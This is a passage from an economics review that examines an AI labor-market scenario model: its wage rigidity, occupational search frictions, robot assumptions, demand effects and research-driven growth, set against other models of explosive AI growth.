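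Wages have to fall this far at ξ = 0 because demand for cognitive work responds weakly to its price. With an elasticity of 0.5, the wage must drop about 2 percent for firms to hire 1 percent more people, and here it must drop enough for them to keep almost everyone even though 45 percent of the work has gone.

In that column, other occupations would also pay nearly three times as much as cognitive ones, yet hardly anybody leaves cognitive work for them. This is because workers in the model quit more when jobs are easy to find, but don't respond to how well those jobs pay. In reality, many office workers would retrain for a job at triple the salary. The model therefore makes flexible wages look worse for cognitive workers than they should, because it keeps people in occupations they would want to leave.

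Stickier wages leave fewer cognitive workers employed but give the group more money in total. The group's total pay (wages times employment) is about 43 percent below its no-AI path at ξ = 0, 31 percent below at 0.5 and 27 percent below at 0.9. Workers who keep their jobs have good reason to resist pay cuts, but this resistance hurts the workers who lose theirs.

### Is 0.5 a sensible value?

Korinek and colleagues say economists have no agreed value for ξ. For people who stay in their jobs, the evidence suggests a value near 0.9. Employers reset base pay about once a year and rarely cut it in dollar terms, so a large gap takes about a decade to close through inflation alone. Pay is far more flexible for people who change jobs. New hires' wages move almost one for one with productivity, and displaced workers who find new jobs earn 10 to 20 percent less.

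The second half of this is weaker evidence than it looks, because those losses are concentrated among people who change occupation. They earn less because their old skills are worth less in the new job, which is little evidence of how fast wages fall in the old one. The model omits these losses and assumes that anyone who moves into the other group earns its full, rising wage from the first day.

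The paper's main argument for 0.5 is that AI would be a large, visible and permanent shock, and that wages become less rigid during such shocks. Wage cuts became common in 2009 and 2020, and real wages fell several percent between 2021 and 2023 because prices rose faster than pay.

A rough calculation supports the choice. The no-AI wage rises about 6 percent between mid-2026 and January 2030, so a wage that ends 11.5 percent below it has fallen about 6 percent in real terms. If prices rise 2 percent a year, that is roughly a pay freeze over the whole period. Employers could achieve most of the extreme scenario's fall in cognitive wages without cutting anyone's salary, although much of the fall comes late and some might need to cut pay in 2029. Fully flexible wages would require employers to cut dollar salaries by a third, which is hard to imagine in three and a half years.

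A little evidence comes from AI itself. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, use data on Claude use to compare 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. They find slower real wage growth in the occupations that use AI more and no detectable effect on employment. At face value, this favors a low ξ. But pay in low-wage manual and service jobs grew unusually fast after the pandemic, which would produce much the same pattern without AI. Results of this kind can also change a lot with the choice of platform data, as Yin and Ogut found.

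### Could exposed occupations grow instead?

The model can't represent the view of the reviewers who doubted that exposed occupations will shrink. As long as ρ is at most 1 and σ is below 1, x can't be negative, so the cognitive target can't rise. Even if AI only assisted workers in the substantial scenario, the target would drop 1.5 percent, because buyers purchase only somewhat more cognitive work when it gets cheaper.

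A stronger response would only partly change that. With σ at 2 and everything else as in the substantial scenario, the cognitive target still falls 3 percent, because AI does three quarters of its work without human help. The target would rise only if AI automated less than about 43 percent of the instances it performs.

In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, University of Toronto economist Gans describes how this might look in the legal profession. Dario Amodei had remarked that when AI automates 90 percent of a job, people all do the other 10 percent. Gans imagines a lawyer who no longer spends hours on routine documents and has more time to understand what the client wants and test a strategy. The client gets better service. If enough people who never used a lawyer now find one worth paying for, the profession could grow.

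That is plausible for law but much less so for cognitive work as a whole. When people spend more on lawyers, they have to spend less on something else, and because cognitive work makes up 62 percent of all employment, much of what they cut is cognitive too. Demand for one service can be very elastic even when substitution between broad kinds of work is low.

The model allows some exposed occupations to grow while the group as a whole shrinks. Every kind of remaining work expands by 39 percent in the extreme scenario, so an occupation gains workers if AI takes over less than 28 percent of what it does. AI's reach varies enough among occupations for this to matter. Anthropic found that Claude already covered 33 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, compared with an average of 22 percent across cognitive occupations. The paper doesn't report results for individual occupations,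 so any such growth doesn't appear in them.

David Autor and Neil Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2025) that what happens to an occupation depends on which of its tasks a machine takes over. If it takes over the easy ones, the remaining job demands more expertise and pays better, but fewer people qualify for it. If it takes over the hard ones, pay falls, and the occupation can grow because more people are able to do it. Growth in an exposed occupation could therefore come with lower pay for the people already in it. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they leave this out, since all cognitive workers in their model are interchangeable and earn the same wage.

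Anthropic's own workforce is an early example of such changes. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents working interactively with staff logged six hours for every hour an employee worked. Employees produced more code and closed more sales per person, and junior technical positions made up a smaller share of hiring. Human attention became the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their week to read everything their agents write, so people now build tools to monitor the agents.

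Those monitoring tasks are new work for humans, which counts against the extreme scenario's assumption that AI creates none. The shift away from junior hires is harder to fit into the model. In the model, new entrants to the labor force join each group in proportion to its size and face no special disadvantage, but real firms may cut back by hiring fewer beginners. These examples don't show whether cognitive employment will grow overall, since a fast-growing AI company can add staff while its customers cut theirs.

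### Robots and the other group

The model assumes that non-cognitive occupations are safe from AI and that displaced workers move into them. But robots could affect those occupations. Sartor and colleagues, whose study also supports the model's division between cognitive and other occupations, built an index of how closely each occupation's abilities match what robotics aims to deliver. It ranks the 22 occupational groups in almost exactly the reverse order of the language-model index (the rank correlation is −0.93), with construction first for robots and last for language models. The robotics index is an upper bound on what robots could affect and doesn't account for cost or what robots can do now.

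Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that existing robots can perform three quarters of physical tasks in the US, which make up 34 percent of all working hours, though mostly in limited settings. Driving and warehouse work are highly exposed, while nursing and general repair are not. But robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at the past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent.

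*로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a news report on the study, puts that rate at about 3 percent a year. It adds that a further 20 percent drop in prices would raise the share of work that robots do more cheaply than people from 0.3 percent to only 0.8 percent. Robots can weld, for instance, but automating a welder's whole job, which also involves ladders, heavy parts and inspections, would cost about five times as much as employing the welder.

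In the extreme scenario, wages in other occupations rise by a third relative to the no-AI path, which would make robots more attractive. Capital also gets more expensive, which offsets part of this. Together with ordinary wage growth and the usual fall in robot prices, these changes would make a robot in 2030 about a quarter cheaper relative to a worker than it is today. By the study's estimates, robots would still be competitive for only roughly 1 percent of working hours. Leaving robots out of the model until 2030 seems safe for the modest and substantial scenarios.

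The 3 percent price trend is a shakier choice for the extreme scenario. Anthropic thinks that scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, and such AI might change the trend. Sartor and colleagues note that installing and programming a robot are major barriers alongside the price of the machine, and AI can increasingly do both. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) found that Claude, working alone, completed a set of robot-dog tasks about 20 times faster than the fastest human team had less than a year earlier.

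Controlling a robot safely in a home or on a building site is much harder. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, 2026) gave current Claude models control of a simulated robot and found that the models often misread their surroundings. In tests designed to provoke failures, one model brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers also point out that, since at least 1983, people have been predicting that general-purpose robots would arrive within about a decade.

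Even with excellent software, companies would still have to manufacture and install millions of robots, which is the best reason to expect robots to have little effect before 2030. Korinek and colleagues end their scenarios in 2030 largely because they leave robots out. If robots did arrive sooner, the 33.6 percent wage gain in other occupations would be the first result to stop holding, because it depends on those occupations needing far more workers than they can find.

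## How displaced workers look for jobs and why unemployment rises

When a company lays off a software engineer because AI has taken over her work, the model counts her as unemployed and gives her some chance of finding a job each month. Unemployment rises because people lose jobs in cognitive occupations faster than they find jobs in other occupations.

In the substantial scenario, by Anthropic's count, 2.5 percent of all workers lose jobs in cognitive work by 2030, and most of them (1.8 percent of all workers) have found a job in another occupation by then. In the extreme scenario, nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones, according to NPR's report on the model.

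### One month in the pool

In normal times, before AI has any effect, the engineer searches for work in a labor force of 10,000 people, of whom 384 are unemployed. Among the unemployed, 176 last worked in cognitive occupations and 208 in other occupations.

She looks for work in both groups at once. Within cognitive occupations her search counts in full. Outside them it counts for only a fraction, μ, because little of what she knows is useful to a firm that wants an electrician. The total search effort directed at each group is

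S_C = U_C + μ × U_N

S_N = μ × U_C + U_N

where U_C and U_N are the unemployed from cognitive and other occupations. Korinek and colleagues call μ the search discount, which is a slightly confusing name, since a lower μ means a bigger handicap. In normal times it is 0.17. The other occupations therefore have 0.17 × 176 + 208 = 238 effective searchers.

Next come the openings. Employers post them to replace people who quit, and growing occupations also post them to expand:

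v_N = (q_N + θ_H × B_N) × ℓ_N / π_N

Here q_N is the monthly quit rate, ℓ_N is current employment, and B_N is the log gap between that employment and next month's target. The posting speed, θ_H, is the fraction of the gap for which employers post openings each month. Employers expect to fill only a fraction π_N of their openings within the month, so they post extra ones. In normal times there is no gap. About 51 people a month quit the other occupations, and with π_N at 0.64, employers post 51 / 0.64 ≈ 80 openings to replace them.

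A matching function then turns searchers and openings into hires:

H = χ × S × v / (S^ι + v^ι)^(1/ι)

The curvature ι is 1.27 and the efficiency χ is 0.76. With 238 effective searchers and 80 openings, the formula gives 51 hires, exactly enough to replace the people who quit. Each full unit of search thus has a 21 percent chance of success, and the engineer's 0.17 of a unit has a chance of 3.6 percent. The same calculation for cognitive occupations gives her an 18 percent chance there. Her total chance of finding a job in a month is

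f_C = H_C / S_C + μ × H_N / S_N = 0.179 + 0.17 × 0.213 = 0.215

At that rate, about half of the people in her position find work within three months. If she becomes an electrician, the model counts her as part of the other group from then on, and she would face the same handicap if she later tried to return to software.

The matching function comes from *Job Destruction and Propagation of Shocks* (2000) by Wouter den Haan, Garey Ramey and Joel Watson. Most empirical studies of matching use the simpler Cobb–Douglas function, which multiplies a power of the searchers by a power of the openings. It works well near normal conditions but puts no limit on hires per searcher. If one with equal exponents were fitted to the other occupations in normal times, it would give 117 hires in a month for 100 searchers and 1,000 openings. Modelers can cap hires by hand, but the cap puts kinks in the simulated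 paths. The function that Korinek and colleagues chose would give 73 hires in the same case, and hires can never exceed 0.76 per unit of search, however many openings there are.

### Where the normal values come from

Most of the data come from the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey used to calculate the official US unemployment rate. Data on job openings come from a government survey of employers known as JOLTS.

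| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed, share of the labor force | 3.8% | Measured, CPS 2025 |
| Chance of finding a job, per month | 0.23 | Follows from the model's other values; 0.22 in the CPS, 2010–19 |
| Monthly quits, cognitive and other | 0.63% and 1.40% | Ratio measured in the CPS; level set to fit the two rows above |
| Share of quits that depends on job prospects | 0.55 | Estimated at 0.53 from JOLTS and the CPS, 2001–19 |
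| Openings filled within a month | 65% | Calculated from JOLTS, 2010–19 |
| Curvature of matching (ι) | 1.27 | Taken from den Haan, Ramey and Watson |
| Search discount (μ) in normal times and the modest scenario | 0.17 | Derived from job changes in the CPS |
| Search discount, substantial and extreme | 0.08 and 0.04 | Assumed |
| Posting speed (θ_H), modest, substantial and extreme | 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50 | Assumed |

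The search discount takes the most work to derive. Between 2010 and 2019, 19 percent of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job found it in the other group, and 11 percent of job-finders from other occupations took a cognitive job. Overall, one job-finder in seven changed groups. (These figures leave out apparent changes that were only errors in recording someone's occupation.)

The 19 percent alone doesn't reveal how much of a handicap the engineer has. If construction firms are hiring heavily, many former office workers will end up in construction even if they search there very inefficiently. Korinek and colleagues get around this by using the flow in the opposite direction as well. In the model, the odds that a cognitive job-finder lands in the other group are μ times the ratio of the two groups' hires per unit of search. The odds for someone going the other way are μ times the same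 ratio upside down:

19/81 = 0.23 = μ × (other rate / cognitive rate)

11/89 = 0.12 = μ × (cognitive rate / other rate)

Multiplying the two lines cancels the ratio and leaves μ² = 0.23 × 0.12, so μ = 0.17.

This assumes that an electrician who wants an office job has the same handicap as an office worker who wants to be an electrician. More importantly, it measures what people did when they could still find work in their old occupations. An engineer who expects another software job within three months has little reason to look at anything else. So μ is low in normal times partly because people don't need to switch, and more of them might if the software jobs disappeared.

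### Why the harsher scenarios use a lower μ

Korinek and colleagues instead expect that people displaced by AI will find it harder to move into non-cognitive occupations than past data suggest. They point out that the 19 percent is an average over very different workers. Among unemployed workers who find a job, 28 percent of sales and office workers find one outside the cognitive occupations, compared with only 10 percent of managers and professionals. A discount fitted to managers and professionals would be about 0.09, close to the substantial scenario's 0.08.

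This supports a low μ only if AI mostly displaces managers and professionals. By the same arithmetic, the discount for sales and office workers would be roughly 0.3, nearly twice the normal value. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers topped Yin and Ogut's reweighted list of exposed jobs, and if AI displaces those workers, even 0.17 is too pessimistic.

The paper also argues that crossing over must be harder when a large part of a group is searching at once, for jobs that employers haven't created yet. That is true, but the model already includes both effects. The matching function lowers everyone's chances when there are more searchers per opening, and the posting speed delays the new jobs. Lowering μ for these reasons partly counts them twice. No data support the extreme scenario's 0.04, and Korinek and colleagues say that neither μ nor θ_H can be estimated precisely,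 because AI hasn't yet displaced many workers.

The posting speed (θ_H) rises from 0.10 in the modest scenario to 0.25 and 0.50 in the harsher ones, so the scenarios with the biggest handicap for displaced workers (μ) also have the fastest job posting. This may be realistic, since firms that are short of staff in a booming economy have good reason to recruit quickly. But faster posting works against the handicap, so not every setting in the extreme scenario makes things worse for workers.

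μ has much the larger effect. With employment as it is in the extreme scenario in January 2030, raising the posting speed from 0.10 to 0.50 increases hires per unit of search in other occupations by about a third, from roughly 0.5 to 0.67. Lowering μ from 0.17 to 0.04 cuts the engineer's share of those hires by three quarters.

### Many openings and few hires

By 2029 in the extreme scenario, cognitive firms are laying people off. In the model, firms that are laying people off don't post openings, so the engineer has no chance of getting another cognitive job. Her search in other occupations counts as 0.04 units, and each unit yields at most 0.76 hires a month. Her chance of finding a job therefore can't exceed 0.04 × 0.76, or about 3 percent a month, no matter how many electricians the country needs.

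The scenario's employment and unemployment figures for January 2030 imply that her actual chance of finding work is about 2.7 percent a month. At that rate, she would have a 28 percent chance of finding work within a year, and about half of the people in her position would still be looking after two years.

Meanwhile, employers in other occupations would be posting about ten times as many openings as normal and filling about one in six of them each month. An unemployed roofer, whose search counts in full, would have a two in three chance of finding a job within a month. So unemployment among cognitive workers would be 17.9 percent even as other occupations had a severe labor shortage.

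That result depends on μ never changing. In the model, the engineer can't search harder for electrical work when software jobs run out, and a year of evening classes wouldn't improve her chances. Real people would do both, especially with pay in other occupations up by a third. Those who lost their jobs in 2027 or 2028 would have some time to retrain, so the model probably overstates their unemployment. The error may be small, though, because an electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four years or more, longer than the whole scenario. Many displaced workers would more likely end up in warehouse or home care jobs, which need far less training.

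Thinking of μ in months can also be misleading. Korinek and colleagues convert survey answers about job searches into values of μ with the rule μ = 0.17 × 3 / months, which treats a three-month search as normal. By this rule, a μ of 0.04 means a search of about 13 months. But under the conditions of January 2030 in the extreme scenario, the typical search would take about twice that long, because the rule accounts for the engineer's handicap outside her old group but not for the disappearance of openings inside it. Someone who expects displaced workers to need about a year, and otherwise chooses the extreme scenario, will get a harsher labor market than she intended.

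### What friction costs the economy

If workers could move freely between the groups at one common wage, GDP in the extreme scenario would be about 44 percent above the no-AI path in January 2030. This figure combines the exact solution in Proposition 1 with the small gain from new ideas. In the scenario itself, GDP is 32.4 percent above the no-AI path. The difficulty of changing occupations and the slow adjustment of wages therefore reduce GDP by nearly 12 percent of its no-AI level, or about $3.9 trillion a year.

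Unemployment accounts for only part of this loss. When Korinek and colleagues rerun the scenario with fully flexible cognitive wages, unemployment falls below its normal level, yet GDP is only 36.6 percent above the no-AI path. Flexible wages recover about 4 of the missing 12 points. Nearly everyone has a job in that run, but millions of people are still doing cognitive work while other occupations are short of workers. The cognitive wage is 42 percent below its no-AI path because one more cognitive worker now adds little to output.

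This suggests that keeping people employed in their old occupations, for example with wage subsidies, would raise output far less than helping them move to new ones. It could still be worth doing for the workers' sake. The model exaggerates this difference, because its workers don't pursue better-paid jobs.

In the substantial scenario, friction reduces output only slightly. If workers could move freely, GDP would be about 9 percent above the no-AI path, compared with 8.3 percent in the scenario.

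### Could a fall in spending make things worse?

Nolan's objection that the model ignores demand is especially relevant to unemployment. People who lose their jobs spend less, so shops and restaurants lay off staff, who then spend less too. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't produce this feedback. All its prices except the cognitive wage adjust immediately, so people buy everything the economy can produce.

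Economists had argued over the same worry earlier in the year, after Citrini Research published a fictional account of 2028 in which AI layoffs set off a downward spiral that nothing naturally stops. Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, replied that prices would stop it. When AI makes a service cheaper, its customers have money left over for other things. If income shifts from workers to the owners of capital, the owners still either spend it or save it, and their savings finance investment. *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) makes a similar case from Say's law, the principle that producing goods also generates the income to buy them.

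Albrecht accepts that panics and downward spirals happen, but thinks anyone who predicts one must give a specific reason why the brake would fail. He also doubts that stories about software companies could explain 10 percent unemployment. In the extreme scenario, unemployment reaches 11.9 percent without any shortage of demand, only because wages for cognitive work fall slowly and people change occupations slowly. His argument is a good answer to predictions of a spiral, but it doesn't rule out high unemployment.

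Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* works out what it would take for the brake to fail. It begins with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. The owners never want more than ten of each a day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing and the owners already have all the food they want, so most of the machines stand idle.

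In the mathematical version, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. If the labor share falls from 60 percent to 5 percent and people buy only slightly more as goods get cheaper, output falls by nearly half. That version leaves out investment, so whatever the owners save is lost. When Imas adds investment, output slumps only if interest rates also can't fall far enough for firms to borrow and invest everything the owners save. He concludes that output is unlikely to shrink, because the labor share would have to fall enormously, wealthy people keep finding new things to want, and governments would step in. But he expects weaker demand to push growth toward the lower end of current forecasts.

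The extreme scenario is far from these conditions. Its labor share is 45 percent, and workers' total pay is slightly above the no-AI path, because people in other occupations gain about as much as cognitive workers lose. Electricians and nursing assistants would make up for much of the spending that office workers cut.

The scenario does not have too much saving either. With Imas's spending rates and the scenario's labor share of 45 percent, investment would have to rise from 15 percent of output to about 31 percent to absorb what people save. The scenario calls for far more than that, since the capital stock ends up larger by almost two years' output. As a result, the return on capital rises, unlike in an economy where interest rates have hit a floor. The model also leaves out the demand effects of building data centers, which would presumably raise spending while construction lasts. Several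 of the paper's reviewers wanted Anthropic to state this omission more clearly.

(Imas also discusses a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which automation reduces output because people save too little. Wages fall, young workers put less aside, and the capital stock shrinks. Each period in that model lasts 30 to 40 years, so it has little bearing on 2030.)

The demand objection is most serious if the investment boom ends early. If investors lost confidence in 2029, with one in six cognitive workers already out of a job and the rest saving more in case they lost theirs, spending and investment would fall together. The model would then understate unemployment and overstate GDP. The Federal Reserve could cut interest rates, and would have room to if rates had risen with the return on capital, but cuts take time to work. The model's figures are better understood as the unemployment caused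 by workers changing occupations, and a recession could add to it.

A lack of competition could reduce output even without a shortage of spending. *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (Barkan, 2024) models an economy in which a single firm sells everything and employs everyone. Once AI is good enough, the firm replaces all its workers because it saves more in wages than it loses in sales. Total production then drops until AI improves further. The US economy is far less concentrated than that, but the result depends on market power, which Korinek and colleagues leave out.

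### Lower pay after a layoff

In the model, an engineer who becomes an electrician doesn't take the usual pay loss of 10 to 20 percent. For some workers, the actual loss is larger and lasts for years. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993) that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in the 1980s were still earning about a quarter less years later.

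In the substantial scenario, the wage in other occupations is 5.9 percent above the no-AI path in 2030, so a worker who switches occupations comes out ahead in the model. If she also took the usual earnings loss of 10 to 20 percent, she would earn 5 to 15 percent less than she would have without AI. In the extreme scenario, the wage in other occupations is up 33.6 percent, and she would still be ahead after a 20 percent loss, at least in a model that starts everyone on the same wage.

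Leaving out these losses doesn't distort GDP or the average wage much. Only 1.8 percent of workers cross over in the substantial scenario, so a loss of 10 to 20 percent for each of them would lower the average wage by 0.2 to 0.4 percent, compared with a gain of 2.1 percent. But the model is a poor guide to how much displacement harms the workers who go through it, as some of the reviewers pointed out.

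### People who retire or stop looking

Everyone who leaves a job in the model is unemployed until they find another. They can't retire early, go back to college, give up looking, or arrange a new job before they quit. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that much past movement between occupations came from people entering and leaving the labor force, and say they chose to focus on those who have to pass through unemployment.

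In the substantial scenario, this choice probably makes unemployment too high. Cognitive employment falls by only 3.9 percent over three and a half years. Retirements could cover much of that if fewer young people started in cognitive occupations, and an office worker who found a job elsewhere before resigning would never be unemployed. The model includes neither effect. New entrants join the two groups in proportion to their size, even while one is shrinking.

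In the extreme scenario, people leaving the labor force would be a sign of distress. Someone with a 3 percent chance of finding work each month may well stop looking, and official statistics count people as unemployed only if they are looking. If a quarter of the jobless cognitive workers gave up, the group's unemployment rate would drop from 17.9 percent to about 14 percent, even though nobody had found a job. A comparison of this scenario with real data in 2029 should therefore include employment in cognitive occupations as well as the unemployment rate.

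## How AI affects research and new ideas

AI could also raise output by helping people discover things, such as better drugs or better ways to run a warehouse. The model represents this with the ideas stock, A, which makes every hour of labor more productive. The effect is tiny. In the extreme scenario, the ideas stock in January 2030 is 0.6 percent above its no-AI path, which accounts for a little over half a percentage point of the 32.4 percent gain in GDP. Korinek and colleagues call this small effect surprising and say it is likely a lower bound.

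### Ideas get harder to find

The growth rate of the ideas stock is

g_A = ν × R^λ × A^(φ_R − 1)

where R is research input and ν is a constant. The paper sets λ at 1, so twice as much research produces new ideas twice as fast. The exponent on A is −2.86. If the ideas stock is 1 percent larger, the same research makes it grow about 2.8 percent more slowly, at 1.62 percent a year instead of 1.67.

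Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. It goes back to Charles Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), which responded to models where a permanently larger research effort makes the economy grow faster forever, but research effort had risen for decades without growth speeding up. In Jones's model, extra research speeds up growth for a while, then new ideas become harder to find and growth returns to its earlier rate, leaving the economy with more knowledge.

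The value of 2.86 comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. In their best-known example, doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip every two years came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the whole economy they estimate an exponent of 3.1, measuring ideas by their effect on TFP and research by the number of researchers that research spending could pay for. Ideas in the Anthropic Institute's model raise only labor's productivity, and labor earns 60 percent of income, so the exponent becomes 0.6 × 3.1 = 1.86. The model also measures research by the goods spent on it. Researchers' wages rise with the ideas stock, so the same amount of goods pays for fewer researchers over time. This adds 1 to the exponent, giving 2.86.

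On the no-AI path, research must therefore grow 2.86 × 1.67 = 4.8 percent a year to keep ideas growing at 1.67 percent. GDP grows only 2 percent a year, so research's share of GDP has to rise, from 3.5 percent in 2024 to 4.1 percent in 2030. "Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI" assumes this rise happens whether or not AI arrives.

### From a larger GDP to more ideas

In the model, AI affects research only through the size of the economy. The government funds research with a tax, and the budget in any year is the same share of GDP with AI as without it. If AI makes GDP 5 percent larger, the research budget is also 5 percent larger. Because TFP grows only 1.00 percent a year without AI, this raises its growth to at most 1.05 percent a year.

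In the extreme scenario, GDP in January 2030 is 0.28 log points above the no-AI path, and so is research. (In dollars, AI adds about $450 billion to a yearly research budget of roughly $1.4 trillion.) If research stayed that far above its path, the ideas stock would eventually settle where the extra difficulty of finding ideas exactly offset the extra research:

Δ ln A = Δ ln R / 2.86 = 0.35 × 0.28 ≈ 0.10

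Ideas would end up about 10 percent above the no-AI path. With these values, the remaining gap to that level closes by about 4.8 percent a year, so getting halfway takes more than 14 years. Most of the extra research also comes late. Of the 0.61 percent gain by January 2030, about 0.35 percentage points arrive during 2029.

| Percent | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research above the no-AI path, January 2030 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
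| Ideas above the no-AI path in the long run, if research stays that high | 0.6 | 2.8 | 10 |
| Ideas above the no-AI path, January 2030 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Growth of ideas in the year to January 2030 (1.67 without AI) | 1.69 | 1.76 | 2.02 |

### What keeps the effect small

The short horizon partly explains why AI adds so little to the stock of ideas by 2030. Even if research had jumped by the full 0.28 log points in mid-2026, ideas would be only 1.7 percent above the no-AI path in January 2030. But the horizon matters much less if research grows a lot. By the same equation, doubling research in mid-2026 would raise the stock of ideas 5 percent by 2030, and a tenfold increase would raise it roughly 35 percent. Anyone who expects AI to act like a huge new population of scientists therefore disagrees with the paper mainly about how much AI increases research, R.

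R stays small because research in the model uses ordinary output. A dollar of research contains the same mix of office work, manual work and machinery as a dollar of anything else, so AI makes research cheaper only as much as it makes everything else cheaper. Korinek and colleagues describe research as bottlenecked by physical tasks, which is fair for drug trials but much less so for mathematics or software.

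If research instead consisted entirely of cognitive tasks, and AI did the same share of them as it does of cognitive work generally, AI would perform 48 percent of research in January 2030 in the extreme scenario. Research would cost about 30 percent less relative to other goods, and the same budget would buy around 90 percent more research than without AI, rather than 32 percent more. By a rough calculation, the stock of ideas would be about 1.5 percent above its no-AI path, which is more than twice the paper's figure but still small compared with the scenario's other effects.

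A second restriction is that companies in the model can't spend a larger share of their budgets on research, though they would presumably want to if AI made research much more productive.

The assumption that λ is 1 works in the opposite direction. It means that extra researchers never duplicate each other's efforts, which seems optimistic if a great many AI systems work on the same problems at once. Past growth rates give a fairly good estimate of the long-run elasticity (0.35) but little information about λ. If λ were 0.5 and the long-run elasticity stayed the same, the gain by 2030 would be about half as large. The equation therefore doesn't guarantee a lower bound, and calling the result one is a judgment about which omissions matter most.

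The value 2.86 may also be unsuitable because it describes decades in which research grew steadily. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the return to research when growth is not steady among the things economists still have to measure.

### Where self-improvement went

The most important assumption is that new ideas don't make AI better. A discovery raises the productivity of everything people do, but it doesn't automate any task or increase the gain from using AI. Automation and the gain from using AI depend on the paths of m, d, a and ψ, which the user sets in advance.

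The model assumes, rather than derives, the gains from recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a better one. Korinek and colleagues describe these gains as "hard-coded" into *a* and say the link deserves further work. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require self-improving AI. So the scenario includes a great deal of AI-driven research, but the benefits appear as cheaper cognitive work, while the stock of ideas hardly changes. The 0.6 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that AI research matters little before 2030.

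This setup rules out a growth explosion, meaning growth that keeps accelerating on its own. The one feedback loop left in the model runs from ideas to GDP to research and back to ideas, and it weakens with each round. A 1 percent larger stock of ideas raises GDP, and with it the research budget, by at most 1 percent, but it also cuts the growth that a given amount of research produces by nearly 3 percent.

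Nor can the user create an explosion by choosing extreme inputs, since m and d both have ceilings. If AI did all cognitive work everywhere for free, the TFP formula without new ideas would give

Δ ln TFP = −2 × ln(1 − 0.6 × 0.624) = 0.94

which means the same inputs would produce about 2.6 times as much. That would be an enormous gain, but it would happen once. Physical work would then hold the economy back.

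### Models in which growth can explode

Two of the economists who wrote the paper have also helped write models that behave very differently. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), which Charles Jones wrote with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, distinguishes two kinds of explosive growth. In the first, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. This can happen if machines do all production while technology keeps improving. In the second, output becomes infinite in finite time. This can happen even when people still do some of the work, provided that automated research responds strongly enough to a growing stock of machines and ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. Nobody expects literally infinite output, so the result means that something outside the model, such as energy, would have to stop the process. The 2019 paper also stresses that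 a few essential tasks that resist automation can prevent both kinds of explosion.

Automating production matters because machines can then build more machines. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) discusses the simplest version, in which output is proportional to the number of machines, so it grows exponentially even if technology doesn't improve. If the machines also improve, they might double in number one year and triple the next. Trammell and Korinek find that automating research alone is less certain to transform growth. It could speed growth up, but the growth rate could stay bounded if some part of research can't go faster.

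Korinek is also a co-author of the model that most directly addresses AI companies. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, divide research into sectors whose discoveries help one another. A stripped-down case with only software shows how the technological feedback works. Let S be how efficiently software uses computer chips, and let I be the effort that goes into improving it:

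growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

If people do the research, I doesn't depend on S, and progress slows as the easy improvements run out. If AI does the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets twice as many AI researchers run. I is then proportional to S, and the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(λ − φ). If λ is larger than φ, each improvement makes the next one come faster.

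The full model adds economic feedback, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fit to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 percent of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result as long as automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

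That claim is much more dramatic than anything in the Anthropic Institute's paper, but it conflicts with the paper less than it seems to. The six years begin once software research is fully automated. The extreme scenario covers only the three and a half years from mid-2026, during which AI never performs all of any broad kind of work. Someone could therefore accept the scenario's numbers for 2030 and still expect an explosion afterward.

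*GATE* (2025), a model by Ege Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, calculates AI's abilities from investment in chips and in research on better hardware and software. This investment determines "effective compute," the amount of computing adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. More effective compute lets AI do more tasks, which raises output, and some of that output goes back into AI. Hardware and software research have separate equations, both with the same form as the ideas equation above. Better software makes every existing chip more useful, but better hardware helps only when somebody buys new chips.

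GATE includes a link from output to better AI, which Korinek and colleagues leave out, but it omits their link from AI to general knowledge. According to its documentation, this omission may make its estimates too conservative. One reason for it is that adding AI-driven progress across the whole economy would, for many parameter values, produce growth too explosive for the model's method of choosing investment to handle well.

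GATE can produce an acceleration or a slow transition lasting decades, depending largely on how much computing power automation needs. Chip supply bottlenecks, energy limits and tasks that are hard to automate all slow the transition. GATE is a poor substitute for the Anthropic Institute's model on jobs, because its displaced workers either move at once to other tasks or leave work permanently. It also has no wages or interest rates. In GATE, an ideal planner makes all investment decisions, while real AI companies compete and might invest too little or too early.

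### AI research that already uses AI

More than one outside reviewer thought the paper underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress. Their concern is clearest for AI research itself, since AI companies increasingly use AI to speed up their own work, as Davidson and colleagues note.

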